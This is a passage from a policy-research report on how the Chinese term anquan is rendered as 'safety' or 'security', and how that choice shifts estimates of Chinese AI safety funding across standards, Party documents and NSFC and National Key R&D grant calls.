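Under the February 2024 version, companies should be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and should attend to "security risks" such as help with malware or with biological and chemical weapons. CSET's rule leads to "security" there because such misuse is deliberate. Concordia AI classifies misuse under safety, so by its definition the same passage would be one of the clearest safety provisions in the document. A search of the translation for "safety" will find the rules on subversive content, while the mention of biological weapons is under "security", the reverse of what a foreign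 researcher might expect.

The passage on deception and self-copying is the closest the standard has come to addressing alignment. It was not in the 2023 draft, and it is not in the main text of the two national versions. TC260's technical document also required companies to assess the supply of their chips and software. The May 2024 draft kept that requirement, but the main text of the final standard did not. The translator's note stayed the same through these changes. It explains the choice of a word, so readers still have to check each version to learn what it covers.

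Companies had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). Registration involves testing the model against a question bank built on these risks, and most of the money spent on that testing goes to content control. An analyst counts this as AI safety spending when following CSET's title and as AI security spending when following the Chinese authors' title.

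### The Third Plenum decision of July 2024

Readers look for policy in the wording of official translations. The Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets domestic policy about every five years, from 15 to 18 July 2024. Its decision calls for 建立人工智能安全监管制度, literally "establishing an AI anquan supervision system". The official English translation is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Concordia AI pointed out that translations of some earlier documents had used "security" instead.

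The earlier documents would also have said anquan, so any shift is in the English translation. It mainly shows how the Party's translators wanted foreigners to understand the sentence. In July 2024 "AI safety" was the term used at international summits, and a translator who wanted to stress hackers or state secrets would not have chosen it. Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), treated the passage as a possible sign that concern about extreme risks had reached the leadership.

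One reason to be careful with the comparison is that the two English words may reflect two Chinese expressions more than a change in policy over time. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security", a stock phrase that TC260's framework also translates with "security". The plenum decision does the same in its chapter on national security, which describes development and "greater security" as reinforcing each other.

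The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), published ten days before the plenum opened, already used "safety", in the phrase "safety and ethics". "Security" also remained in use after the plenum. TC260 chose "safety" for its governance framework that September and presented the framework as a way to build consensus among governments and international organisations, but the same committee's standard for companies in China still had "security" in its English title. The intended audience explains this difference at least as well as a change of mind does.

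The surrounding Chinese text is better evidence of what anquan means than the English word used to translate it. In a bilingual text of the decision, the sentence comes at the end of a paragraph on 公共安全, "public security", which also covers disasters, workplace accidents, food and medicines. Anquan appears repeatedly, and its English translation changes each time to fit the word next to it.

| Chinese | Official English |
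|---|---|
| 公共安全 | Public security |
| 安全生产 | Workplace safety |
| 食品药品安全 | Food and drug safety |
| 生物安全 | Biosafety and biosecurity |
| 网络安全 | Cybersecurity |
| 人工智能安全 | The safety of artificial intelligence |

Most of these neighbours are about protecting the public from harm, which supports "safety". However, AI appears in the same sentence as cybersecurity, and the paragraph is in a chapter on national security. The translators used both words for biology but only one for AI, though the same reasoning would have justified "AI safety and security".

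In August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, explained how the decision would apply to the internet, which gives a further check on the translation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* summarises his plans as holding "safety/security bottom lines" through standards for testing and emergency response. The misuse he wanted to prevent included leaks of personal information, fabricated information and infringement of intellectual property. These resemble the concerns of the generative AI standard much more than they resemble loss of control.

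In February 2025, the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, discussed AI risks under public security, alongside disaster prevention and food safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It also reports that a revised national emergency plan listed AI among the risks to monitor, next to animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Emergency planners have reason to worry about accidents whether or not an attacker causes them, so a reader may infer that AI had become a matter of public protection at the highest level. But the word "safety" does not establish that the leaders meant alignment, or that funding for it would follow. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) similarly argues that Chinese ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally from Western ones.

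### The China AI Safety and Development Association

An organisation's name is harder to translate than a sentence, because there is little text around it. The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, appeared in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up. Its Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, which DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

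The organisation's Chinese name puts development before safety. Its English name reverses the order and replaces "research network" with "association". To foreign guests in Paris, the organisation therefore seemed to be chiefly about safety.

DigiChina argues that anquan clearly means "safety" in this setting, because the association's founders were addressing AI safety summits and safety institutes. An official list of summit events called the association the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute. The argument is convincing for the association's diplomatic work but weaker for its members' work at home, where, as DigiChina also notes, anquan keeps both senses and pairs with "development" in one of Xi Jinping's central slogans. The association's English-language website added to the confusion by referring to dialogue with "AI *security* research institutions around the world".

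The association's membership is also mixed. Its eight founding bodies include Tsinghua and Peking Universities, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and CAICT, whose white paper had counted censorship and network defence as part of AI anquan. Adding the members' budgets to a total for AI safety because of the association's English name would be a mistake, since it is a consortium whose members each have their own funding and their own understanding of anquan.

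Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, days after its Chinese counterpart had used "safety" in its English name. The usual Chinese translation doesn't show the British change, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

### Both words with a slash

Jeffrey Ding usually translates *anquan* as "safety/security" in his newsletter, ChinAI. His 2018 DigiChina translation of excerpts from an official white paper on AI standards, however, has the heading "Safety, Ethics, and Privacy Issues". ChinAI's account of CAICT's 2026 tests uses "safety/security" in all five categories, but the headline has only "Safety Evaluations". Another ChinAI issue uses "safety/security" in the title of a CAICT report, but the commentary uses both "AI security risks" and "AI safety benchmark".

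Ding does not explain the form in either issue, but there is a good case for it. Using either English word alone would leave out some of the risks that coding models pose and attribute to CAICT a distinction it did not draw. Concordia AI does something similar. Its newsletter is called *AI Safety in China*, but issue #23 translates the supervision duty in the amended Cybersecurity Law as "safety/security oversight". The same Chinese phrase, 安全监管, was translated as "oversight systems to ensure the safety" in the plenum decision.

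Readers cannot use the label "safety/security" to sort work into the two subjects. All five of CAICT's categories have this label in English, although one of them is AI for anquan. The slash can mean that a test covers both subjects, that it covers one and the translator cannot tell which, or that the Chinese word has two senses. Counting a grant for "AI safety/security" under both headings inflates the sum of the two, and leaving it out makes both too small. A combined column avoids these errors but doesn't show how much funding goes to each subject.

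Guessing how to split the label between safety and security would be worse, because even careful writers disagree about which of the two covers content control. Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine in Shanghai, explains AI safety as human control over AI, and AI security as content security and cybersecurity. By those definitions, the generative AI standard is overwhelmingly about security, but CSET, which divides the terms differently, calls it mostly safety. An expert quoted in the magazine says it is sometimes unclear which meaning anquan has in Chinese policy documents and industry papers.

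One advantage of the slash over a translator's note is that it stays in the title when someone copies it. CSET's footnote gives a reason that readers can test against the text, but the footnote is lost when someone pastes the title into a database, and "Basic Safety Requirements" then looks like a settled description. If the title has "safety/security" in it, the next reader can still see that the choice between the two words is open. To make that choice, the reader has to go back to the Chinese document and find out what the work was supposed to protect, and from what.

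## Sorting the topics of two Chinese grant calls

Two call guides from NSFC's information sciences department show how far topic descriptions can settle what anquan means. The generative AI call, "basic research on generative AI" (生成式人工智能基础研究), took applications in January 2024, and the data science call, "frontier exploration in data science and AI" (数据科学与人工智能前沿探索), followed in November 2024. Both guides use anquan repeatedly, though neither title contains it.

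A topic counts here as AI anquan if NSFC uses the word in describing it, and the work described determines which of the six meanings applies. If anquan is only one item in a longer list, only that item counts. If the description fits several meanings about equally well, the money is not assigned to any one of them.

### The generative AI call

NSFC planned to fund six projects at RMB 500,000 each, or RMB 3 million in total, from March 2024 to February 2025, according to its guide to the generative AI call. Hong Kong Baptist University (HKBU) listed the same six directions, funding and term in a notice inviting its staff to apply.

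| Direction | Chinese title | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge in generative models | 生成式模型的智能涌现机理研究 | Not anquan |
| New, more efficient network designs | 面向生成式模型的新型高效神经网络架构研究 | Not anquan |
| Efficient training and running of large models | 大模型的高效训练和推理方法研究 | Not anquan |
| Strategies for value and anquan alignment | 大模型的价值观和安全对齐策略研究 | Alignment |
| Automatic evaluation of generative models | 生成式模型的自动评价方法研究 | One item of six is anquan, meaning unsettled |
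| Models for particular industries and professions | 生成式人工智能的行业、专业模型研究 | Not anquan |

The alignment direction is the easiest to sort because its title contains 对齐 (alignment). NSFC wants techniques that fit human value preferences, work in new situations and withstand adversarial pressure, so that models become more harmless and more effective. It refers to "human values" (人类价值观), not to the "socialist core values" that companies must enforce under the standard on generative AI services. A team could still measure harmlessness with test questions written for that standard, and some of its work would then be content control. The description does not require this, so the whole direction goes under alignment.

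For the evaluation direction, NSFC lists six qualities for researchers to learn to measure: factual accuracy, usefulness, logic, 安全无害性 (anquan and harmlessness), following instructions, and handling long documents. Only the fourth uses the word anquan. A benchmark for it might check whether a model refuses to explain how to make a bomb, which would be safety work, or whether it repeats political claims that the state forbids, which would be content control. The guide gives no further detail. Factual accuracy could arguably count as anquan too, because TC260 includes invented output among the risks in its framework.

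#### The press label

Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (January 2024) mentioned a grant programme "for generative AI safety and evaluation", announced the month before. The article did not name the programme, but it was almost certainly this call. The article's account of state funding drew on Concordia AI, whose *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) lists an NSFC call worth RMB 3 million with safety in two of its six research directions. Concordia AI describes the two as value and safety alignment, and automated evaluation, which matches the guide. The timing also fits, since HKBU asked applicants for their ethics paperwork by 5 January.

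The magazine's label accurately describes two of the call's six directions but omits the other four, which fund theory, cheaper computing and commercial applications. An analyst who relied on the label would count the full RMB 3 million as AI safety funding. If each direction receives an equal share, counting Concordia AI's two directions in full gives RMB 1 million, and counting only alignment gives RMB 500,000. A search of grant titles for anquan will find nothing, so the call would add zero to the total.

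None of these sums is large. Concordia AI converts the RMB 3 million to about $400,000. Sixth Tone reported that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, and raised the programme only to ask whether it signalled a shift. Counting the whole call as safety matters more when someone calculates growth. If an analyst does this for one year but sorts a later call by topic, funding may seem to shrink when it has not.

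### The data science call

The data science call was much larger. In its guide, NSFC offered RMB 35 million in direct costs for 10 to 15 two-year projects (2025–2026), averaging RMB 2–3 million each. Spending the full amount at that average would take at least twelve projects, because eleven at RMB 3 million would use only RMB 33 million. The call had twelve topics, and each applicant had to choose one. A natural reading is therefore that NSFC planned to fund one project per topic and up to three more, though it did not promise this.

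Four topics concern training data, five concern generative technology, and the other three come under the heading 人工智能治理与安全, "AI governance and anquan". NSFC says in its introduction that China's rules on AI governance and anquan are incomplete, and asks for a "reliable and controllable" framework.

#### Trustworthy interaction between people and machines

The topic 人机智能可信交互评估, "evaluating trustworthy human-machine interaction", is about agents that run on large language models. Its title does not contain anquan, but its description uses the word three times. NSFC wants researchers to study the anquan and privacy risks that arise when a single agent perceives and plans, and when several agents work together. It also wants them to develop better "transfer attacks", which an attacker designs against one model and then uses on another, and to explain why agents are vulnerable to them.

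This topic is mostly about protecting AI systems from attack. NSFC justifies it by the variety of 安全风险 (anquan risks) and the complexity of "attack and defence scenarios" (攻防场景), and security researchers routinely use attack methods. The topic may also include some accident prevention, because an agent can misread its surroundings and delete the wrong files without being attacked. A project on such errors alone would fit the title but not much of the description.

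#### Inherent anquan and controllability

The description of 模型内在安全可控理论 ("theory of the inherent anquan and controllability of models") begins with gaps in the verification of algorithms and their lack of robustness. It calls for ways to analyse a model's weaknesses by working backwards from its neurons, the small computing units inside it. This work could serve accident prevention, alignment or protection against attack, although the title might lead an English reader to expect research on keeping powerful AI under human control.

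NSFC then asks for a theory of copyright protection for large models, and for "watermarks" and "fingerprints" that let owners recognise their model even when they can see only its answers. This part is plainly protection of AI systems, since it defends a company's property against theft.

The last part covers how models and users interact and how to discover "abnormal behaviour" (异常行为). The Chinese phrase could mean abnormal behaviour by the model or by the user. If it means the model, the work is alignment or accident prevention, and if it means the user, the work is defence against misuse or attack. The next clause is about detecting and correcting anomalies, which weakly suggests the model, because software cannot do much to correct a user.

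This topic can't be sorted as a whole, because applicants did not have to cover everything in a topic (不要求覆盖某一研究方向下全部内容). Two teams could have received money under the same heading for different kinds of anquan, one for a project on watermarking and the other for a project on neurons.

#### Recognising generated content and aligning models

The topic 生成内容识别与价值观伦理对齐方法 ("methods for recognising generated content and aligning values and ethics") also covers several subjects, but NSFC separates them with semicolons, so each can be sorted.

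One part covers methods for recognising AI-generated content in many settings. It fits best under content control, as does the risk of unlabelled output in TC260's framework, although recognising fake voices can help prevent fraud as well as enforce censorship. Another part belongs under alignment because it covers 安全对齐 ("anquan alignment"), value and ethical alignment, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The remaining part, on testing generated content for unfairness and repairing it, belongs under accident prevention, because this kind of bias is a fault in the model that harms the people it describes.

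#### The nine other topics

None of the nine descriptions outside the governance heading contains anquan, but two address hallucination (幻觉), which other Chinese bodies treat as an anquan problem. A topic on reliable datasets aims to reduce hallucination, and a topic on industry models includes techniques to suppress it. CAICT tested for hallucination in the May 2025 round of its AI anquan benchmark. A researcher reducing hallucination could therefore have a grant that NSFC classifies as data science and a test result that CAICT classifies as AI anquan.

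Another topic is building large models with more personality and humanlike manners that can regulate users' emotions, and testing them in areas such as counselling. TC260 later listed emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots as a risk. The topic description does not mention this risk, and a project might either study it or add to it, so the topic does not count as anquan.

### One university's two English words

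NYU Shanghai announced the call to its faculty in English in *2024 NSFC Special Program "Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence"* (2024). The summary uses "governance and safety" three times for 治理与安全, but the list of funding areas uses "Governance and Security of Artificial Intelligence" for the same phrase. The list also translates the topic on inherent anquan as "Theoretical Foundations of Intrinsic Security and Controllability in Models".

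The university did not explain the change, and nothing in the Chinese text accounts for it. Of the twelve English topic titles in the notice, none contains "safety" and one contains "security". The title of the alignment topic contains neither word, so a search of the titles for either one would miss the work that most English speakers would call AI safety. A search of the Chinese titles for anquan would miss it too, since the word appears only in the title of the topic on inherent anquan.

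NYU Shanghai also put the three governance topics under the wrong subheading, "Intelligent decision theory and key technologies in complex manufacturing processes", which was probably left over from another notice. A careful analyst would notice the mismatch, but a program that sorts grants by heading would count RMB 8.75 million of AI anquan research as factory automation.

### Money for each meaning

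NSFC set no budget for individual topics, so any estimate needs an assumption. The simplest is that every topic in a call receives an equal share.

Dividing the generative AI call's RMB 3 million equally among its six directions gives RMB 500,000 each. The count includes the alignment direction's full share. Anquan is one of six qualities in the evaluation direction, so the count includes one sixth of that direction's share, or about RMB 83,000.

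If the data science call's RMB 35 million is divided equally among its twelve topics, each receives about RMB 2.92 million. The three governance topics then receive RMB 8.75 million, a quarter of the money. Dividing the recognition and alignment topic's share equally among its three parts gives each part about RMB 0.97 million.

| Meaning (RMB million) | Generative AI call | Data science call | Both |
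|---|---|---|---|
| Accident prevention | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Alignment | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.47 |
| Protection of AI systems | 0 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| Cybersecurity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Content control | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| National security | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anquan, meaning unsettled | 0.08 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| Not anquan | 2.42 | 26.25 | 28.67 |
| Total | 3.00 | 35.00 | 38.00 |

By this estimate, about RMB 9.3 million of the RMB 38 million is for AI anquan of some kind, and about RMB 1.5 million is for alignment. A keyword count would include all RMB 38 million because both guides contain the word anquan. That total is about four times the estimate for anquan and 26 times the estimate for alignment.

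The total for anquan is more reliable than its division into meanings. The meaning is unsettled for almost a third of the total, nearly all of it from the topic on inherent anquan. If every project under that topic were about watermarks and theft, funding for protecting AI systems would double to RMB 5.8 million. If they were all about abnormal behaviour by models, and an analyst counted that as alignment, alignment funding would rise to RMB 4.4 million.

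The rule about the word anquan also affects the amounts. Counting the dataset topic as accident prevention, because of its work on hallucination, would raise that row from RMB 0.97 million to RMB 3.9 million. Some analysts would do this, and TC260's framework would support that choice.

The assumption of equal shares may also be wrong. For the generative AI call, it is exact if NSFC chose one project for each direction, since every project receives the same sum. The error could be larger for the data science call. If NSFC funded fifteen projects, one for each topic plus three more on content recognition and alignment, that topic would receive four fifteenths of the money, about RMB 9.3 million instead of RMB 2.9 million. It could also receive nothing if no application was good enough.

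### Other NSFC calls

Concordia AI sorted two more NSFC calls in the same list from spring 2024, both by the number of research directions. One offered RMB 20 million across eleven directions, or about RMB 1.8 million each if divided equally. Its safety-relevant direction covered poisoned data, backdoors, adversarial samples, and the evaluation of fairness and reliability. Most of those subjects concern protecting AI systems, and Concordia AI includes them because it treats robustness against attack as a safety topic. The other call, run with the telecoms company China Unicom, had nineteen directions, one of which covered value alignment and bias in large models for speech synthesis. The slide's heading refers to NSFC's first projects on value alignment, but the equal-share estimate for the mostly defensive direction is more than three times the RMB 500,000 estimated in the same way for the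 alignment direction of the generative AI call.

Alignment also appears in a 2024 call from NSFC's management sciences department on business administration in the age of generative AI, *2024年度国家自然科学基金委员会管理科学部专项项目指南*. One research item is to adjust the design of "digital agents", which deal with customers and colleagues, based on 人类价值对齐 ("human value alignment"). The aim is to help companies use such agents well, so an analyst might classify the item as either alignment or ordinary product design.

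The Major Research Program on explainable and generalizable AI raises the opposite question, whether work without the anquan label should count. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), translated by CSET, gives deep learning's poor robustness and explainability as reasons for the programme. It lists seventeen funding directions, none of which contains the word "safety" or "security".

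The sums are larger than in the two calls above. NSFC planned about fifteen small projects at RMB 400,000 each (RMB 6 million), six medium ones at RMB 3 million (RMB 18 million) and three large ones at RMB 8–12 million (RMB 24–36 million), for a total of RMB 48–60 million. Concordia AI treats research that explains the inner workings of frontier models as a branch of safety research. That definition does not cover the whole programme, whose directions include virtual cells, rare diseases, chemical reactions and an operating system. NSFC usually mentions explainability as a desirable quality in a tool for science or medicine. Only the directions on the basic theory of deep learning and large models come close to studying how general models work, and they too would need sorting project by project.

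CSET's translators note that 可解释性 can mean either "explainable" or "interpretable", and they chose "explainable". AI safety researchers mostly use "interpretability", so an English search for that word could also miss the programme, even if an analyst had decided to include it.

NSFC's 2026 guide to the same programme keeps the reasons and the three core scientific questions almost unchanged, and anquan is not among them. The University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (March 2026) describes a recent NSFC call as part of a drive to bring AI into scientific discovery, with many projects using generative AI in fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing. Neither the programme nor that call puts as much emphasis on governance and anquan as the data science call, which set aside a quarter of its topics for them.

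### Checking against awarded projects

A list of winning projects would be the best test of this sorting. NSFC announces winners for some rounds. Its information sciences department, for example, published the results of its 2024 "original exploration" programme in December 2024. NSFC also has a public database of finished projects that lists each one's title, lead researcher, institution, dates, funding amount and abstract. Projects from the generative AI call ended in February 2025, so their records can appear there once the final reports are in. Projects from the data science call run until 31 December 2026, so their final reports are still to come.

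NSFC required applicants in both calls to write their chosen direction at the top of the application. With that line from each winning application, an analyst could count the projects in each direction instead of assuming equal shares. For the topic on inherent anquan, the analyst would still have to read the abstracts.

Titles alone would not be enough. An older record in the database, for a project that ran from 2011 to 2013 with RMB 350,000, is titled 面向高速网络内容安全处理的专用系统结构. 内容安全 usually means content control, so the title can describe hardware for inspecting what passes through a fast network. It can equally be translated as a system for the "secure processing" of web content, which sounds like network defence. A headline from April 2025 on the department's news page is similarly ambiguous. It announces progress by Chinese scholars in 大语言模型安全, the anquan of large language models, but does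 not show whether they made models harder to attack, less likely to cause harm or better at refusing forbidden questions.

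## How the definition of anquan changes a funding total

Any total for AI safety funding depends on two numbers for each programme: the money in it, and the share of that money that an analyst counts as AI safety. If M is the money and s is the share, the total for n programmes is

T = (M₁ × s₁) + (M₂ × s₂) + … + (Mₙ × sₙ)

In a keyword count, s is 1 for every programme whose text contains the chosen word and 0 for the rest. Topic-level coding gives values in between. For NSFC's generative AI call, M is RMB 3 million, and s is 1 in a keyword count for anquan but one sixth in topic-level coding that counts only alignment.

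Funders publish the budget M, but analysts have to choose the share s themselves. The choice matters most in large programmes. One percentage point of a RMB 375 million programme is RMB 3.75 million, more than the whole generative AI call. Two programmes from the 2023 round of the National Key R&D Program illustrate this, because both are much larger than the NSFC calls and their guides rarely use anquan to mean AI safety.

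### Cyberspace Security Governance

The first programme is 网络空间安全治理, "Cyberspace Security Governance". Its call guide, *“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2023年度项目申报指南* (2023), offers RMB 228 million of central government money for 19 tasks in four areas: internet infrastructure, data, online harms and content, and new technologies. Most of the work is ordinary cybersecurity, such as finding flaws in the domain name system, verifying the identity of phone callers and tracking sensitive data that leaves the country.

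One of the six tasks in the direction on online harms and content requires researchers to trace and block at least 12 kinds of malicious traffic, including ransomware, botnets and hidden VPN traffic. Many people in China use VPNs to reach foreign websites that the state blocks, so the same grant could both protect them from criminals and cut them off from foreign news.

AI is central to three of the six tasks. The first is to identify the stance, emotions and intentions of social media users during political, economic and cultural controversies. The second is to predict how opinion spreads across at least 50 media platforms in China and abroad. Its targets include at least ten strategies for spreading messages, which should reach at least 60% of the intended audience, so part of this work is closer to propaganda than to filtering. The third is to produce tools that connect clues for police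 investigators, and only the Ministry of Public Security could recommend applicants.

A self-driving task in the new technologies direction belongs under protection of AI systems. Its stated aim is to combine functional safety (功能安全) with cybersecurity, but all its technical targets concern attacks. Teams must recognise at least 20 kinds of cyberattack with an average accuracy of 98%, and develop at least 20 methods of attack-and-defence testing. No target covers errors the car makes without being attacked, such as misjudging a pedestrian.

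### Social Governance and Smart Society

The second programme, 社会治理与智慧社会科技支撑, supports the Party's "Peaceful China" (平安中国) policy on public order. Its guide, *“社会治理与智慧社会科技支撑”重点专项2023年度公开项目申报指南* (2023), lists 25 tasks and RMB 375 million in funding. Ten of them come under 社会安全, "social anquan". These include identifying poisons, investigating gas explosions, tracing products made from endangered animals and building a portable device that draws drinking water from the air for border police in dry regions.

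Four of the ten tasks rely heavily on AI. Police would use it to match faces across gaps of 20 years or more in child-trafficking cases, to spot illegal border crossings in satellite images, and to separate the DNA of several people in one sample. The fourth task would help victims of online insults, defamation and privacy violations, but it also covers "cognitive guidance" (认知引导), which means steering public feeling through personalised recommendations.

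A task under another heading resembles AI safety work in its method, but its purpose is content control. Researchers are to audit the recommendation algorithms of video platforms from outside, without seeing the code. AI safety researchers also test systems this way. The harm in this case is content that draws viewers away from "mainstream values" (主流价值观), and the broadcasting regulator will try out the results.

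The two tasks closest to AI safety are under "scientific regulation", and neither title contains anquan. One task includes a benchmark for the risks of AI models that banks use to rate borrowers or detect fraud. The task's background section mentions discrimination and privacy breaches by algorithms, and its keywords include "trustworthy AI". The rest of the task concerns synthetic financial data and leaks. The other task is to monitor cross-border payments for money laundering. It includes research on explainable machine learning and on testing models for performance, privacy, security and robustness.

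### Money for each task

Neither guide lists every task's budget, but both allow a better estimate than an equal split. In the cyberspace programme, five tasks will each fund two young-scientist projects at RMB 2 million per project, or RMB 20 million in total. The main text lists only 18 of the 19 tasks, so the nineteenth must be the project on the separate "challenge list" (揭榜挂帅), a warning system for oil and gas pipelines that can receive up to RMB 22 million. If it receives the full amount, RMB 186 million remains for the other 13 tasks, or about RMB 14.3 million each.

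In the social governance programme, three young-scientist projects receive RMB 5 million each. The other 22 tasks share the remaining RMB 360 million, or about RMB 16.4 million each. The programme also has a challenge list for countering drones and personalising education, worth up to RMB 36 million, which is not counted in the 25 tasks or the RMB 375 million.

The table lists the 13 tasks in which AI is a main tool or the subject of the work, and the purpose is some kind of anquan.

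| Task | Role of AI | Purpose | RMB million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyberspace Security Governance** | | | |
| Analysing social media users' stance and intentions | Tool | National security | 4.0 |
| Predicting and influencing the spread of opinion | Tool | National security | 14.3 |
| Connecting clues for cyber police | Tool | Policing | 14.3 |
| Defending self-driving systems | Subject | Protection of AI systems | 14.3 |
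| **Social Governance and Smart Society** | | | |
| Identifying people in trafficking cases | Tool | Policing | 16.4 |
| Detecting illegal border crossings | Tool | Policing | 16.4 |
| Separating mixed DNA samples | Tool | Policing | 5.0 |
| Finding online abuse and its organisers | Tool | Content control | 16.4 |
| Finding illegal advertisements | Tool | Content control | 16.4 |
| Warning of contentious short-video topics | Tool | National security | 5.0 |
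| Auditing recommendation algorithms | Subject | Content control | 16.4 |
| Assessing AI models in finance | Subject of one part in five | Accident prevention | 16.4 |
| Monitoring cross-border payments | Subject of two parts in five | Accident prevention | 16.4 |

Other readers could list more tasks, since most of the task descriptions include the word 智能 ("smart" or "intelligent"). One borderline case is a campus system that detects bullying on video, because the same task also covers schools' carbon emissions. Another is the "smart" pipeline warning system. Including both would add about RMB 38 million.

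### From RMB 641 million to RMB 1.5 million

The two programmes and the two NSFC calls have a combined budget of RMB 641 million. This sum illustrates how totals change. It is not an estimate of China's annual spending, because the guides date from 2023 and 2024, projects run for one to five years, and many other programmes are missing. Spread evenly over the longest terms allowed, the money comes to about RMB 172 million a year.

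The next table shows the same money counted under seven rules. The NSFC columns use the estimates from sorting those calls by topic. Some rows differ from their totals by 0.1 because of rounding.

| What the analyst counts (RMB million) | Generative AI call | Data science call | Cyberspace programme | Social governance programme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every programme with anquan in its guide | 3.0 | 35.0 | 228.0 | 375.0 | 641.0 |
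| Only programmes or directions with anquan in the heading | 0.5 | 8.8 | 228.0 | 140.9 | 378.2 |
| Anquan work with AI as tool or subject | 0.6 | 8.8 | 46.9 | 124.5 | 180.8 |
| Anquan work with AI as subject | 0.6 | 8.8 | 14.3 | 26.2 | 49.8 |
| The same, without content control | 0.6 | 7.8 | 14.3 | 9.8 | 32.5 |
| Accident prevention and alignment | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0 | 9.8 | 12.3 |
| Alignment | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

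Searching only the headings for anquan, instead of the full text, removes RMB 263 million. Most of that is for the 15 social governance tasks outside the direction on social anquan. These tasks cover courts, online media, financial and market regulation, customs and education. The heading search still counts the whole cyberspace programme, because anquan is in the programme's name. Reading the tasks and keeping only those that involve AI cuts the total to RMB 181 million.

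Removing the projects that use AI only as a tool cuts the total by almost three quarters, to about RMB 50 million, the largest proportional fall so far. Most of the money removed was for police forensics, border surveillance and opinion monitoring. Leaving out content control then removes the audit of recommendation algorithms and the NSFC work on recognising generated content.

Counting only safety, meaning accident prevention and alignment, gives RMB 12.3 million, about one fiftieth of the original figure. The cyberspace programme contributes nothing to this total only because its self-driving task is classified by its targets. An analyst who went by the task's stated aim could count it as accident prevention, which would raise the total to RMB 26.6 million. The ambiguous NSFC topics could add as much as RMB 3 million more.

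Matching funds also make the total uncertain. Most of the cyberspace tasks require them, usually at least RMB 1.50 for each RMB 1 of state money and three times the state money in a few cases. By the same task estimates, this would add at least RMB 345 million and bring the programme to about 2.5 times its published size. That difference is much smaller than the factor of 52 between the keyword count and the safety count, but an analyst should still say whether the total includes matching funds.

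### Counting too much and missing work

An analyst can wrongly include work on content control, policing or network defence because it is labelled anquan. They can also miss safety work that has a different label, such as "trustworthy" (可信), "controllable" (可控), "explainable" (可解释) or "aligned" (对齐).

The heading search makes both errors. Its total of RMB 378 million includes the water collector for border police but omits the two financial regulation tasks, which account for RMB 9.8 million of the RMB 12.3 million of safety work. The total is about thirty times too large, yet it leaves out four fifths of the safety funding. An analyst can't correct a keyword total with a standard discount, because the discount would reduce the irrelevant funding without adding back the missing tasks.

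A draft guide from the new-generation AI programme illustrates the second error. *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议*, which officials circulated for comment, has 16 tasks, three of which have the word anquan in their descriptions. In the first, it is part of "safe and trustworthy" (安全可信), one of four qualities that more general AI should have. In the second, it is part of "grain security" (粮食安全), in a task on predicting agricultural disasters. In the third, it is an area where researchers might apply game-playing AI.

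The search would miss a task on laws for trustworthy AI, in which researchers were to propose legislation on assessing the risks of AI products and on the transparency, fairness and controllability of algorithms. It would also miss the part of a task on large foundation models that aims to make the models explainable and therefore more trustworthy. Most English-speaking analysts would put the legal task under AI governance and might count the explainability work as safety research. They would probably leave out all three tasks that the search finds, or at most keep a small part of the first of those.

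Adding more keywords helps only to a limited extent, because they also have several meanings. "Controllable" often describes technology that China can make without foreign suppliers, as in the phrase 自主可控, which the cyberspace guide applies to wireless chips and cloud systems. "Explainable" may describe a classroom model that represents how pupils learn, as in another task in the 2022 draft.

#### Anquan as a passing requirement

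The programme's 2026 guide, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, has a clearer example of anquan as one condition in a task about something else. It sets out six tasks, nearly all of them about using AI for science. The task with the most projects is on "science agents", which form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results in fields such as chemistry and drug discovery.

The office asks for a larger system that can schedule these agents automatically, coordinate them and run them safely or securely (安全运行). The word anquan appears nowhere else in the task. The targets are a 95% success rate on main tasks, a large gain in research efficiency, at least 30,000 users and at least five scientific breakthroughs. A team could meet all of them without doing any safety research, although a careful team would still need to stop an agent from ordering a dangerous reaction.

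Another task in the guide is real safety work. It comes under the heading 科学发现安全可信服务中台, a "safe and trustworthy" service platform for scientific discovery, and covers tools that detect and repair hallucinations in scientific models. These tools should find at least 90% of false citations and reduce the average hallucination rate by at least 15% in core uses. Most of this is accident prevention, but some of it is protection of AI systems, because the office also mentions attackers who poison the external tools a model uses.

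The title of the hallucination task contains 对齐 ("alignment") in the phrase 机理对齐, which means agreement with scientific mechanisms, such as the laws of chemistry, rather than human values. A search for 对齐 would therefore count the task as alignment research, although its main purpose is to stop models from getting science wrong.

The guide does not give a budget, so the number of projects is the only available measure. The office plans up to 43 projects, including as many as 18 on science agents and three on hallucination. A keyword count of task descriptions would therefore count 21 of the 43 projects as AI anquan, while a count by topic would include only three.

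### Targets for safety spending

The counting rule also affects whether a funder meets a spending target. Sixth Tone reported that in late 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University called for 10% of AI capital to go to safety. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, signed an international appeal for a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety.

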